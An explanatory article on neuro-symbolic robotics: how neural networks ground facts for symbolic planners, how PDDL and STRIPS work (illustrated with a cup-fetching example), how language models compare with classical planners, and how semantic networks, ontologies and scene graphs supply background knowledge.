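# Neuro-symbolic robots: learned perception, symbolic planning and explainable reasoning

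## Robots that see with neural networks and plan with symbols

Neuro-symbolic robotics combines two approaches to artificial intelligence in one machine. Neural networks, which learn from examples, interpret images from the robot's cameras. Symbolic programs, which work through explicit facts and rules, choose the robot's actions. Symbolic programs have controlled robots since the field began. More recently, neural networks have become good enough at recognising things to supply those programs with facts about a real room.

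A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Training compares the network's outputs on many examples with the right answers and adjusts the parameters slightly each time to reduce the error. After training on enough pictures of cups, the network gives a high score to a new picture of a cup, even though nobody has written a description of what a cup looks like. What it has learned about cups is spread across its parameters.

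A symbol is a discrete token with a fixed meaning, such as "cup" or "in", which a program can store and combine by rules. A camera image is a long row of numbers that vary smoothly. A robot can use symbols as predicates, which are named properties or relations that are true or false of objects, such as open(x) for "x is open" and in(x, y) for "x is in y". A predicate applied to particular objects gives a fact, such as in(cup, cupboard). A system's symbolic state is the set of facts it takes to be true at a given moment.

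### One errand, from image to movement

Suppose someone asks a household robot to bring a cup to the table, and the cup stands in a closed cupboard.

A neural network turns images from the robot's camera into facts. Many recent systems use a vision-language model (VLM), a network trained on images and text from the web that can answer questions about pictures. For example, when a person or program asks whether the cupboard in a kitchen image is open, the VLM answers no, and the program records that open(cupboard) is false. Researchers call this linking of symbols to sensor data "grounding". The network learns to recognise a closed door, but a person usually decides in advance which predicates, such as open, it can report on.

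The cup does not appear in the image, so the fact in(cup, cupboard) has to come from the robot's memory, from a person, or from opening doors and looking. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for simulated households that gets such facts by looking. A VLM proposes facts such as INSIDE(apple, fridge) and picks the next place to inspect, while an ordinary program keeps the record of facts. The program accepts a claim about an object's location only when several viewpoints, or a successful interaction with the object, support it.

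Once the facts are in place, a search program called a planner looks for a sequence of actions that leads from the current symbolic state to the goal, on(cup, table). It needs an action model, which describes what each action requires (its preconditions) and what it changes (its effects). For example, taking a cup out of a cupboard requires an open cupboard and an empty hand. Afterwards, the hand holds the cup and the cupboard no longer contains it. The resulting plan is to go to the cupboard, open it, take the cup, go to the table and put the cup down. In the classic arrangement, this stage involves no learning. A person writes the action model, typically in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), and the search is conventional software.

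The household agent of Albinhassan and colleagues changes only the planning step of the classic arrangement. A language model suggests how the plan might continue, software blocks every action whose preconditions do not hold, and a tree search compares the remaining continuations. Every plan it produces is therefore executable according to the action model, but is executable in the simulated house only if both the action model and the facts from the first stage are correct. The agent completed 94.5 to 99.5 per cent of tasks on one household benchmark and 90.3 to 97.8 per cent on another, depending on the size of the model it used. Its smallest version, with 4 billion parameters, beat a 27-billion-parameter VLM that chose actions straight from images by 32 and 63 percentage points on the two benchmarks. Most of the agent's failures occurred while collecting the facts.

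To carry out a plan step such as "take the cup", the robot needs a skill, a low-level controller that converts sensor readings into motor commands until the action is complete. The agent above did not need such controllers because the simulated households come with ready-made actions. Engineers can program skills by hand, but robots increasingly learn them from demonstrations. *Learning Neuro-Symbolic Skills for Bilevel Planning* (2022) pairs a written symbolic description of each skill with two learned networks. The description gives preconditions such as HandEmpty(robot) and effects such as Grasped(robot, stick), and it is the only part the planner uses. One network produces the movement, and the other proposes concrete targets for it.

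A robot controlled by a vision-language-action model (VLA) would skip most of these stages. A VLA is a VLM trained further on recordings of robots so that it outputs robot movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, traces the term to RT-2, which expressed robot movements as text tokens so that a language model could produce them. On the cup errand, a VLA would take in the image and the sentence "bring the cup to the table", output a short burst of movement, and repeat with a new image, without needing a list of facts or a plan.

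This contrast has recently become less sharp. Some VLAs write out subtasks or reasoning before they move, and one such method raised the success rate of OpenVLA, an openly available VLA, by 28 percentage points without new robot data. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, introduced in October and November 2026, control robot arms by planning the task, then writing and running control code.

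### Why neither half was enough

Hand-written symbols fail when the world differs from what their designers expected. In *Neuro-Symbolic Robotics*, a 2025 survey led from Bogazici University in Istanbul, Ugur, Ahmetoglu and colleagues point out that a logically correct plan can still fail because its symbols are too coarse for the situation. For example, the predicate open(cupboard) must be true or false, but when the door is ajar, whether the robot's hand fits through depends on the width of the gap, which the predicate leaves out. A sliding door, a different gripper or a child lock can each invalidate an action model that worked before. In *Merging symbolic and data-driven AI for robot autonomy* (2025), Meli, Sridharan and colleagues note that symbolic methods also tend to need extensive prior knowledge of the robot and its surroundings, and that they require a lot of computation at the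 level of detail needed for physical contact.

Neural networks cope far better with variety in images, but they can fail when objects move even a short distance. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, describe a VLA that put a can of alphabet soup into a basket on command, as in its training demonstrations. When they moved the basket five centimetres to the left, the robot put the soup on the floor. Kadam and Parsa report that two widely used VLAs, OpenVLA and π0, succeed more than 90 per cent of the time on a standard simulated benchmark, but their success rate drops to zero once the objects shift slightly from their training positions.

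Both symbolic planners and neural networks can fail after small changes, but it is harder to find out why a network failed. When a planner fails, an engineer can read its action model and look for the missing precondition. Most recent vision-language-action models (VLAs) have between three and seven billion parameters, which an engineer cannot inspect in the same way. Researchers can often translate a language model's intermediate activity into words, since the model produces words. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) explains that these tools do not carry over cleanly to VLAs, which produce motion.

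Researchers can partly interpret these networks, however. Grant and colleagues recorded the internal activity of a vision-language-action model (VLA) during one task and injected it while the camera showed a different scene. The arm reproduced the recorded task's movement in 99.6 per cent of 1,968 episodes, so the recorded activity contains at least part of what drives the motion. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) cites work that splits the internal activity of two VLAs into largely interpretable components. But *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) describes the internal mechanisms of VLAs as "largely a black box", and only a handful of studies have looked inside them.

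### Ways of joining the halves

The cup robot uses the simplest coupling, in which a network supplies facts to a planner. Ugur and colleagues class it as "intertwined", meaning that the neural part generates what the symbolic part works on. They consider this coupling effective where it applies but limited to well-structured environments, because the predicates and rules stay fixed. The planner also has no access to the network's confidence in a fact such as "the cupboard is closed", and it cannot correct the fact if it is wrong. *A Fully Differentiable Neuro-Soft-Symbolic Framework for Perceptual Task Planning* (2026) proposes keeping graded values throughout planning, so that errors in the plan can also be used to retrain the perception.

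Networks can also help write the symbolic descriptions. In some systems a person still chooses the predicates, and the robot learns from demonstrations which of them belong in each action's preconditions and effects. Other systems discover the symbols themselves. DeepSym, one of the systems in the Bogazici survey, trains a network to predict how a scene will look after an action and passes the information through a narrow layer of ones and zeros. The patterns in that layer serve as symbols, and they corresponded to properties such as "rollable" and "insertable". A robot that had pulled at many doors and drawers might similarly form an unnamed category of things that move when pulled. In the most automated systems, a language model writes the whole symbolic program. The control code from the Gemini 4 models probably belongs in this group too.

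In a third arrangement, a plan steers a network, which may be a full VLA. Ugur and colleagues call systems "coupled" when the neural and symbolic parts combine their outputs or support one another. Researchers usually add a plan to handle long tasks. Chavan, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Neuro-Symbolic Procedural Reasoning for Long-Horizon Vision-Language-Action Manipulation*, describe VLAs as competent at short skills but brittle in long procedures, and add an explicit graph of the dependencies between steps. Neau, Falomir and colleagues (2025), in *GraSP-VLA*, derive the action model from human demonstrations and use it to run VLA skills in sequence. Duggan, Lorang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Is Not Right*, compared a PDDL planner above learned controllers with a fine-tuned π0 on simulated versions of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The planner-led system did better and used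 much less energy. Towers of Hanoi is close to an ideal case for a planner because its rules are few and exact, so the advantage may be smaller in a cluttered kitchen.

Engineers can also use rules only while training a network. For example, they might penalise the network whenever it tries to take a cup from a closed cupboard, then deploy the network without the rules. In *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, Mättas, Järv and Tammet credit this kind of coupling with the largest share of measured performance gains in the papers they coded. Their survey covers work up to the middle of 2026 and extends well beyond robots. They count a method as neurosymbolic if explicit symbols take part in either learning or inference. A stricter definition, which requires symbols to take part in reaching each decision, would exclude a robot trained this way because it acts without explicit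 facts or a plan that someone could read.

The Bogazici taxonomy also has a "translation" class, for systems that convert between neural and symbolic forms. An example is extracting a decision tree or a small state machine from a trained network, often so that engineers can verify its behaviour. Another class, "non-uniform", covers systems that lack a complete neural or symbolic half, such as RT-2. Because such models have no symbolic component to process their symbols, Ugur and colleagues judge their plans "neither explainable nor verifiable". They also conclude that no robot architecture yet makes full use of both halves. An older and more general scheme by the computer scientist Henry Kautz sorts neuro-symbolic systems into six patterns. The cup robot matches the one he writes as Neuro|Symbolic, in which the symbolic stage takes the network's output as its input.

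### The claim about explanation

Researchers build such hybrids both for performance and so that people can understand them. Ugur and colleagues list explainability among the strengths that symbolic systems have and neural ones lack, and the hybrids in their survey are meant to benefit from both approaches. Meli and colleagues credit hybrid frameworks with transparent planning and diagnostics. *NS-VLA* (2026) describes a VLA with added symbolic structure, which it presents as a way to achieve "data-efficient, robust and interpretable" robot control.

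Part of the idea's appeal is that the robot can explain its actions. In the cup errand, if someone asks why the robot opened the cupboard, the system can return the goal on(cup, table), the fact in(cup, cupboard), and the rule that an object can leave a cupboard only when the cupboard is open. A person who has never trained a neural network can follow that answer and dispute any part of it. A VLA making the same movements would have no such record unless its designers had trained it to produce one.

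The general claim is that a robot has explainable reasoning if it recognises things with neural networks and chooses its actions with a symbolic planner, because a person can read its facts, rules and plan. This argument needs four premises to be complete.

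## Planning languages: facts, actions and plans

A person can read a robot's facts, rules and plan only if engineers write them in a precisely defined notation. The usual one, PDDL, builds on rules that two researchers at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) devised for a robot around 1970.

### A planning problem

A planning problem consists of objects, predicates, actions, an initial state and a goal. The initial state is the set of facts that are true at the start, and the goal is a set of facts that must be true at the end. Each action *a* has three sets of facts: its preconditions, pre(a); the facts it makes true, add(a); and the facts it makes false, del(a).

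An action is applicable in a state *s* if *s* contains all of its preconditions:

pre(a) ⊆ s

To compute the next state, s′, the planner removes the deleted facts and then adds the new ones:

s′ = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a)

Facts that an action's effects don't mention stay unchanged. A plan is valid if each action is applicable in the state that the previous actions produce and the final state contains the goal.

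Engineers write actions as templates with variables, such as take(x, c) for taking item x out of container c, and the planner fills in the objects. *PDDL-ART* (Kamale and Berenson, 2026) describes the two files that make up a PDDL task. The domain file defines the types of object, the predicates and the action templates, while the problem file lists the particular objects, the initial state and the goal. The same domain file can therefore be used for every errand in a kitchen, with a new problem file for each.

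### From Shakey to PDDL

Between 1966 and 1972 SRI developed Shakey, a wheeled robot with a television camera that moved between rooms and pushed blocks. Its first planner was a theorem prover written by Cordell Green. He expressed the effect of each action as a logical formula and had the program prove that a state satisfying the goal existed. The plan could be read off the proof.

Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, pointed out a serious drawback in Green's approach, which also needed formulas for everything an action leaves unchanged. When the robot rolls across a room the boxes stay where they are, but the prover might have to re-derive a box's position after every move. Researchers call this the frame problem. To avoid it, STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, lists the facts that each action adds and deletes, and assumes that all other facts persist. It still uses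 a theorem prover, but only to check whether the preconditions or the goal follow from a single state. Nilsson and Fikes circulated this note while they were still writing the program, and the published paper, also titled *STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971), followed a year later.

In 1998 a committee chaired by Drew McDermott of Yale created PDDL for a competition, so that planners from different research groups could work on the same problem files. *PDDL* (Ghallab, Howe and colleagues, 1998), the committee's manual, limits the language to the "physics" of a domain, meaning its predicates, the possible actions and their effects. The language deliberately leaves out "advice" about which actions to use for which goals. An engineer can therefore read a PDDL description of a kitchen without knowing how any particular planner works.

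The 1998 version of PDDL had more features than most planners could handle, including hierarchical actions, which expand into smaller actions. According to the International Planning Competition's *PDDL papers*, the version for the 2000 contest dropped many unused features, including hierarchical actions. Later versions added numbers, durations and other extensions, but the Australian National University's *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL* notes that most planners support only the STRIPS subset or a small extension of it.

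### The cup errand in PDDL

Suppose the robot can reach both the cupboard and the table from where it stands, so that it does not need to walk. The domain file then needs three actions:

```
(define (domain kitchen)
  (:requirements :strips :typing)
  (:types item container surface)
  (:predicates (open ?c - container)
               (in ?x - item ?c - container)
               (on ?x - item ?s - surface)
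               (holding ?x - item)
               (hand-empty))

  (:action open-door
    :parameters (?c - container)
    :precondition (hand-empty)
    :effect (open ?c))

  (:action take
    :parameters (?x - item ?c - container)
    :precondition (and (in ?x ?c) (open ?c) (hand-empty))
    :effect (and (holding ?x)
                 (not (in ?x ?c))
                 (not (hand-empty))))

  (:action place
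    :parameters (?x - item ?s - surface)
    :precondition (holding ?x)
    :effect (and (on ?x ?s)
                 (hand-empty)
                 (not (holding ?x)))))
```

The problem file describes this particular kitchen and errand:

```
(define (problem fetch-cup)
  (:domain kitchen)
  (:objects cup - item
            cupboard - container
            table - surface)
  (:init (in cup cupboard) (hand-empty))
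  (:goal (on cup table)))
```

Question marks introduce variables. PDDL puts the predicate inside the brackets, so in(cup, cupboard) becomes (in cup cupboard). A "not" in an effect deletes a fact. The first action is called open-door because Ghallab and colleagues do not allow an action and a predicate in the same domain to share a name.

The valid plan has three steps:

| Step | Facts required | Facts removed | Facts true afterwards |
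|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | in(cup, cupboard), hand-empty |
| open-door(cupboard) | hand-empty | none | in(cup, cupboard), hand-empty, open(cupboard) |
| take(cup, cupboard) | in(cup, cupboard), open(cupboard), hand-empty | in(cup, cupboard), hand-empty | open(cupboard), holding(cup) |
| place(cup, table) | holding(cup) | holding(cup) | open(cupboard), on(cup, table), hand-empty |

The final state contains on(cup, table), so the plan reaches the goal. It also leaves the cupboard open, because the goal covers only the cup. Anyone who wants the door shut has to add a closing action to the domain and a matching condition to the goal.

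Opening the door makes open(cupboard) true, which the robot needs to take the cup. Taking the cup makes holding(cup) true, which it needs to place the cup on the table. Planning researchers call each such dependency a causal link. It consists of an earlier action, the fact that action makes true, and the later action or goal that needs the fact. If another action deletes the fact in between, the link breaks. For instance, a robot that opened the cupboard and then shut it again could not take the cup. If no chain of links leads from a step to the goal, an engineer can remove that step from this kind of plan without harm.

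### How a planner finds the plan

The simplest planner starts from the initial state, tries every applicable action, and repeats this from each new state until it reaches the goal. The cup problem requires almost no search, because only open-door is applicable at the start and the robot can reach only four of the 32 states that the five possible facts could form.

The number of possible arrangements grows very quickly with the size of the problem. Twenty items that can each be in any of ten places have 10^20 arrangements. Even for the basic STRIPS language, deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, so no known method is fast on every problem.

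Planners therefore estimate which states are closest to the goal and explore those first. LAMA, a widely used planner, relies partly on landmarks, which are facts that must be true at some point in every plan that reaches the goal. In the cup problem, open(cupboard) and holding(cup) are both landmarks. A state in which the cupboard is open has fewer landmarks left to achieve, so it looks closer to the goal.

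STRIPS reasoned backwards from the goal instead. In an example by Nilsson and Fikes, a robot started at place a, with object B at place b and object C at place c. The goal was to have B at place k and C anywhere other than c. The program determined that pushing C would help, that the robot had to be at c to push it, and that the robot could get there from a. It left C's destination open until it turned to B, which the robot could push only from b. It then chose b as C's destination, which saved the robot a separate trip. The finished plan was to go to c, push C to b, and push B to k.

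### What a valid plan guarantees

A planner is sound if every plan it returns is valid. It is complete if, given enough time and memory, it finds a plan whenever one exists. Some planners can also prove that a problem has no solution. For example, if an engineer deleted open-door from the kitchen file, the robot could take no action in the initial state, and the planner could prove that the robot cannot fetch the cup.

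Checking a plan is much easier than finding one. A validator steps through the plan, as in the table above, checking each action's preconditions and, at the end, the goal. Researchers usually use a program called VAL.

Kamale and Berenson note that a planner's guarantees hold only "with respect to the provided model". A valid plan can still fail on a real robot, for example because the arm cannot reach the cup.

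One assumption is that the initial state is complete. Ghallab and colleagues specified that any fact missing from the initial state counts as false, unless the domain declares a special open-world option. Because of this closed-world assumption, the problem file above does not need to state that the cupboard is closed, and engineers do not have to list everything that is false. For a robot, however, a fact may be missing because its camera has not seen the object. If nobody supplies in(cup, cupboard), the cup has no location in the planner's model of the kitchen, and the planner will correctly prove that no plan exists. Leaving out hand-empty has the same result, because the hand is then neither empty nor holding anything.

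The action model also has to list every relevant effect. Ghallab and colleagues give the example of a briefcase with a paycheck in it. Someone wants to take the briefcase to the office but leave the paycheck at home. The description of moving the briefcase has to include moving everything inside it. If the modeller forgot that effect, a planner given this goal would return a single step, moving the briefcase. The plan would be valid under the model, but the paycheck would end up at the office.

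The basic formalism assumes that every action has exactly its listed effects and that nothing else changes the world. The kitchen file cannot represent a dropped cup, or a person taking the cup while the robot opens the door. A robot can partly make up for this by checking the state after each action and replanning if something unexpected has happened.

### When language models plan well

Until recently, language models were poor planners, so it was easy to argue for a separate planner. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) found that this had changed in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. The paper's current version includes Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model.

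The researchers generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including stacking blocks, running an elevator and coordinating planetary rovers. Some tasks involved up to 477 blocks or plans of more than 1,000 steps. Each language model received the PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt at each task and could not use tools. The researchers checked its plans with VAL. For comparison, they gave three classical planners 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. Two of these, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, had won tracks of the 2023 competition.

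The researchers also repeated the test with every action, predicate and object name replaced by a random string. This makes no difference to a classical planner, but it stops a language model from using what it has learned about words such as "truck" or "drive".

| System | Tasks solved of 360, ordinary names | Tasks solved of 360, random names |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
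| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved the most tasks when the names were ordinary and came within three tasks of the best planner when they were random. It solved all 45 tasks about collecting spanners to tighten nuts, compared with 30 for Scorpion Maidu, but only 16 of the rover tasks, compared with 34 for LAMA.

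Memory of similar problems may explain part of the result. Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning showed that it consistently recognised four of the eight domains from their structure, even with random names. But in the other four, it solved only seven fewer tasks in total with random names than with the original ones, so recognition cannot account for most of its success. Stronger models have come out since, so the table probably understates what language models can now do.

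One reply is that a sound planner guarantees that any plan it returns is valid, while a language model's plans are only usually valid. Scorpion Maidu failed on 126 tasks, more than Gemini 3.1 Pro's 115, but a sound planner that runs out of time returns no plan. A language model can return a plausible plan with a missing step, and a robot that follows it might reach for a cup through a closed door.

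This reply is weaker than it looks, because engineers can check the language model's plans with a validator. Corrêa and colleagues did this with VAL and discarded every plan that failed. The household agent described earlier goes further and blocks inapplicable actions while the language model is still planning. In both cases, every plan that gets through is valid under the action model, just as a classical planner's would be. A given plan also has the same causal links whichever program proposed it. Soundness therefore depends on checking plans against an action model, which engineers can do without a classical planner.

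Another advantage of classical planners is that they can prove a task is impossible. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, included ten unsolvable tasks in their benchmark of 50. In one, the robot's grippers were neither free nor holding anything, much like the kitchen problem without hand-empty. The language models recognised that a task was unsolvable in only 32 of 360 attempts. The four models, versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, were older than most of those that did well in the table above, so this rate is weak evidence about current models. Corrêa and colleagues counted only valid plans, so their results do not show whether newer models would do better on impossible tasks.

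Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues also tested the models as agents that acted one step at a time and could inspect the state at any point. The best success rate on solvable tasks was 40 per cent, down from 77.5 per cent when models wrote the whole plan in advance. The agents inspected the state before only 7.3 per cent of their actions, and most failures came from attempting an action whose preconditions did not hold. The researchers recommend that a validator, rather than the model, decide when an action needs checking.

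Classical planners also keep a decisive advantage when the plan has to be as short as possible, according to Corrêa and colleagues, whose tests accepted any valid plan. In the block-stacking tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro often moved every block to the table and rebuilt the towers from scratch, which works but can waste many moves. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) accepts that language models have largely caught up on success rates and examines the length of their plans.

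The most practical difference for a robot is probably how much computing power and energy the planners need. The classical planners ran on one processor core and typically solved tasks within seconds. DeepSeek-R1 alone needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory, and the language models used orders of magnitude more energy. A household robot could run LAMA on board, but to use a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 it would have to send its planning problems to a data centre.

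### Planning with a hierarchy of tasks

The plans so far are flat lists of actions. Barták (2026), in *On Trustworthy, Explainable, and Verifiable High-Level Autonomy via Hierarchical Planning*, a paper from the AAAI 2026 conference, argues that robots and other agents should also have explicit knowledge of how large tasks break down into smaller ones. The formal version is a hierarchical task network. It adds rules, called decomposition methods, of the form

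T → T₁, …, Tₙ [C]

A method lets an agent carry out task T by completing smaller tasks T₁ to Tₙ under constraints C, such as a required order. For example, fetch(cup, table) might break down into get-out(cup, cupboard) and place(cup, table), and get-out into open-door and take. A second method for get-out could omit open-door when the cupboard is already open. The planner chooses among the methods until only basic actions remain, and the preconditions of those actions must still hold.

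A hierarchical planner produces a tree of tasks as well as a list of actions. The causal links show that opening the door made it possible to take the cup, while the tree shows that opening the door was part of getting the cup out, which was part of fetching it. Barták treats the tree as a formal explanation that people can check quickly against the task model. The hierarchy can also speed up planning greatly, because it rules out combinations of actions that no method would produce.

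A hierarchical planning agent limited to its methods cannot respond to situations their designer did not foresee, even if its basic actions would be enough. Researchers have proposed letting planners insert actions from outside the hierarchy, but most hierarchical planners do not yet support this. Hierarchy also makes it harder to check a plan given only as a list of actions. A validator can easily test the preconditions by simulation, but working out which tree could have produced the list is NP-hard, so it may take impractically long for large plans.

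Barták's paper is a research agenda and reports no new experiments. He claims that neural networks still lag at planning, based partly on a 2023 study that the results of Corrêa and colleagues have superseded. His argument about explanation does not depend on that claim, because a person could still read and check the tree if a language model proposed the decomposition.

The paper's main proposal is plan correction, which means making a faulty sequence of actions valid with the fewest insertions and deletions. If the sequence contained only take and place for the cup, for example, a correction program would insert open-door at the start. If the sequence were empty, the program would have to produce the whole plan for reaching the goal, so ordinary planning is a special case of plan correction.

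Sometimes, however, the validator rejects a sequence that works in practice. The model is then wrong, and someone has to correct its methods or action descriptions. Experienced people still have to design and maintain these models, and Barták describes this work as one of the main bottlenecks of symbolic AI.

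## Semantic networks, ontologies and scene graphs

The planner in the kitchen example could do nothing until someone supplied the fact in(cup, cupboard). A visitor looking for a mug in an unfamiliar kitchen does not have that fact either, but will try the cupboards first, because people usually keep cups there. To do the same, a robot needs general knowledge about mugs, cups and cupboards in a form that a program can search.

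### Inference along links

A semantic network is a graph whose nodes stand for objects or concepts and whose labelled links stand for relations between them. Programmers first built such networks for artificial intelligence and machine translation, but philosophers, psychologists and linguists had used earlier versions, as Sowa notes in *Semantic Networks*, an encyclopedia article. A small network for the mug might look like this:

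```
blue-mug --instance-of--> mug --is-a--> cup --usually-in--> cupboard
```

To find the blue mug, a program starts at the mug's node in the network and follows the links. The blue mug is a mug, a mug is a cup, and cups are usually in cupboards, so the robot should look in a cupboard. Programmers call this inheritance because mugs inherit what the network records about cups. Nobody has to enter a usual place for each kind of cup.

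Using such networks as a computer's memory goes back to Ross Quillian's *Semantic Memory* (1966). Quillian wanted a memory that could support inference, because an earlier system that stored plain text could find relevant passages but could not reliably answer questions that used different terms from the text. A trained person built the memory by hand, partly from dictionary definitions. Given two English words, the program traced links outward from both until the paths met, then composed English sentences about how the meanings were related.

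Quillian's *The Teachable Language Comprehender* (1969) described a program that used a similar memory to interpret text. Each node had one compulsory link to a more general node, called its superset. For example, Joe Smith's superset might be man, whose superset might be person. Other links recorded how the node differed from its superset, such as that a client is a person who employs a professional. When the program read "lawyer's client", it found that a lawyer is a kind of professional, checked that the grammar fitted, and concluded that the client employs the lawyer. It searched one link further out at a time, so it found close connections before distant ones.

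### What a link means

Quillian used the superset link to connect Joe Smith to man and also man to person, although Joe Smith is an individual and man is a category. Using one link for both relations can lead to bad inferences. For instance, a system could wrongly infer that the blue mug comes in many sizes because mugs do.

William Woods raised a more general objection in *What's in a Link* (1975), writing that there was "currently no 'theory' of semantic networks". One of his examples is a node linked to "telephone" and "black". The node could represent the idea of a black telephone, the claim that all telephones are black, or the claim that some are. The drawing is the same in each case, so its meaning depends on how the programs that read it use the links.

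A link from mug to cupboard is similarly ambiguous. It could mean that every mug is in a cupboard now, that mugs are usually in cupboards, that the robot should put mugs away there, or that the robot last saw one there. Knowing where to put mugs away could help a robot tidy up, but it wouldn't reliably help the robot find a mug during breakfast.

Woods concluded that designers must specify what each type of link means as well as which links are allowed. He separated structural links, which define what a node stands for, from assertional links, which claim something about it. Later systems such as KL-ONE were meant to remove the ambiguity with explicit definitions, which a program could use to work out where a new category belonged. In *Meaning and Links*, which revisits his 1975 paper, Woods argues that the same issues arise in database tables, records with fields and object-oriented programs.

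A semantic network also needs a connection to the outside world. In a 1967 passage reproduced by the University at Buffalo, Quillian defined a word's full concept as all the nodes that a search from its starting node can reach, plus the relations among them. On that definition, the meaning of "open" consists of more nodes and relations, none of which helps a robot tell whether the door in front of it is open. Woods argued that knowing the meaning of a simple statement requires criteria for deciding whether it is true, and that a procedure could supply them. In the robots described here, that procedure is usually a neural network applied to a camera image. Woods expected such procedures to sometimes give no answer, as happens when a door is out of view.

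### Ontologies, knowledge graphs and scene graphs

Researchers use overlapping names for these structures. Sowa, for example, classes the linked data of the Semantic Web as one large semantic network. The table gives the usual distinctions, with PDDL for comparison.

| Structure | Contents | Kitchen example | Usual source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic network | Objects and concepts joined by labelled links | A mug is a cup | People |
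| Ontology | A formal vocabulary of types and relations, with rules | If x is inside y, then y contains x | People |
| Knowledge graph | Many facts, each a subject, a relation and an object | (blue-mug, inside, cupboard-2) | People, databases or a robot's records |
| Scene graph | The rooms and objects of one place and how they are arranged | cupboard-2 is in kitchen-1, next to the sink | Sensor data |
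| PDDL domain | Types, predicates and action templates | Taking an item requires an empty hand | People |

An ontology meets much of Woods's demand because its rules specify what a program may infer from each relation. Many robot ontologies use the Web Ontology Language (OWL), whose rules can state that one relation is the inverse of another, or that two relations in a row imply a third. For example, if a robot has a hand and the hand holds a cup, the robot carries the cup.

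OWL also treats missing facts differently from PDDL. Olivares-Alarcos, Foix and colleagues (2025), in *Ontological Foundations for Contrastive Explanatory Narration of Robot Plans*, explain that knowledge graphs usually follow an open-world assumption, under which a missing fact is unknown. To record that a cup is not in the cupboard, a system has to add an explicit negative statement. PDDL normally treats a missing fact as false, so software that copies facts from an ontology into a PDDL problem file can make unknown facts false without any warning.

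### What actions change

A semantic network or ontology can represent that the cupboard is closed and that a person can open it, but it does not normally include a rule for computing the next state after someone does. PDDL provides that rule. Combining the two can fix the briefcase problem from the previous section, in which a modeller forgot that moving a briefcase also moves the paycheck inside it.

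If the ontology has a rule that anything inside a container is wherever the container is, the modeller needs to describe only the briefcase's movement, and the program infers the paycheck's new location. A planner that uses this rule would reject the one-step plan, because the paycheck would end up at the office.

*Plan your Self-Adaptation! Ontology-Mediated Task and Architecture Co-adaptation Planning for Robots* (2026) describes three ways of giving a planner access to such rules. Software can write the ontology's implications into each action's preconditions, work out the relevant answers beforehand and add them to the domain, or turn the rules into derived predicates, which the planner computes from other facts in each state. Derived predicates are generally fastest, but they work only for rules of a restricted form, roughly "if these facts hold, then so does this one". In all three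 cases, the software analyses the ontology first, then gives the planner an ordinary planning problem.

### OntoPlan: one vocabulary for the scene and the planner

In *OntoPlan*, Nam, Cho and colleagues (2026) built a system in which the ontology and the PDDL domain share names. Each type in the ontology is also a PDDL type, and each relation is also a predicate. Language models interpret the instruction, search the scene for relevant objects and write the goal. The PDDL planner Fast Downward then finds the actions.

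The system stores a building as a set of facts and applies OWL rules to infer more. In one house, the rules expanded 2,908 stored facts to 19,394. If the robot carries a toothbrush into the exercise room, the system updates only the robot's location. The rules then place the toothbrush in that room and on that floor, and its old inferred location disappears.

The buildings came from a dataset of 3D scene graphs, which represent a building's floors, rooms and objects and their positions. Software such as Hydra can build these graphs from sensor data in real time, and a real robot would need something similar. Nam and colleagues took the facts from the dataset's annotations rather than from perception, added objects by hand and at random to make larger scenes, and assumed that the robot knew about every object. They also wrote the vocabulary and used a fixed set of 16 actions. The tests therefore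 show how well the system plans with a complete and correct description of the scene.

Under those conditions, OntoPlan succeeded on 89 per cent of 150 household instructions in five buildings, with up to 1,269 objects in a scene. SayPlan, which gives a language model parts of a scene graph as text, succeeded on 27 per cent. DELTA, in which a language model writes planning problems for Fast Downward, succeeded on 13 per cent. All 149 plans that OntoPlan returned were executable in the symbolic model. Of its 17 failures, 13 came from picking the wrong object or place. In one case, it took "the study" to be a bedroom when the instruction meant the home office.

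The ontology's contribution is harder to measure. When the researchers put the whole scene into the prompt and removed the search tool, success stayed about the same, at 87 per cent, although the amount of text rose steeply with the size of the building. When they replaced the planner and its feedback loop with a single call to a language model, success fell to 31 per cent. They did not test removing the OWL rules alone. The best evidence for the shared vocabulary is indirect. DELTA's language model had to write its own planning problems and often left out objects or facts that the plan needed. A plain database with matching names might have prevented many of those errors too.

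All three systems used GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The planning results in the previous section suggest that a current model would probably narrow the gap, especially for the version without a planner.

### Large bodies of knowledge: HARMONIC and KnowRob

OntoPlan's vocabulary covers a few kinds of object and relation. *HARMONIC* (2024) describes a robot architecture with much broader knowledge. Its strategic layer interprets what the robot perceives, makes decisions and plans actions. This layer uses an ontology of 9,000 concepts and a lexicon that links about 25,000 English word and phrase senses to them. It also has profiles of the people and robots on a team, including their roles, skills and preferences. A separate tactical layer processes sensor data and controls the motors.

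The concepts and word meanings exist before the robot enters a room, but it has to perceive what is in the room. The figures of 9,000 and 25,000 measure how much knowledge the system has, not how often a robot succeeds with it. A large vocabulary should help with unusual requests, but people have to keep its entries correct and consistent.

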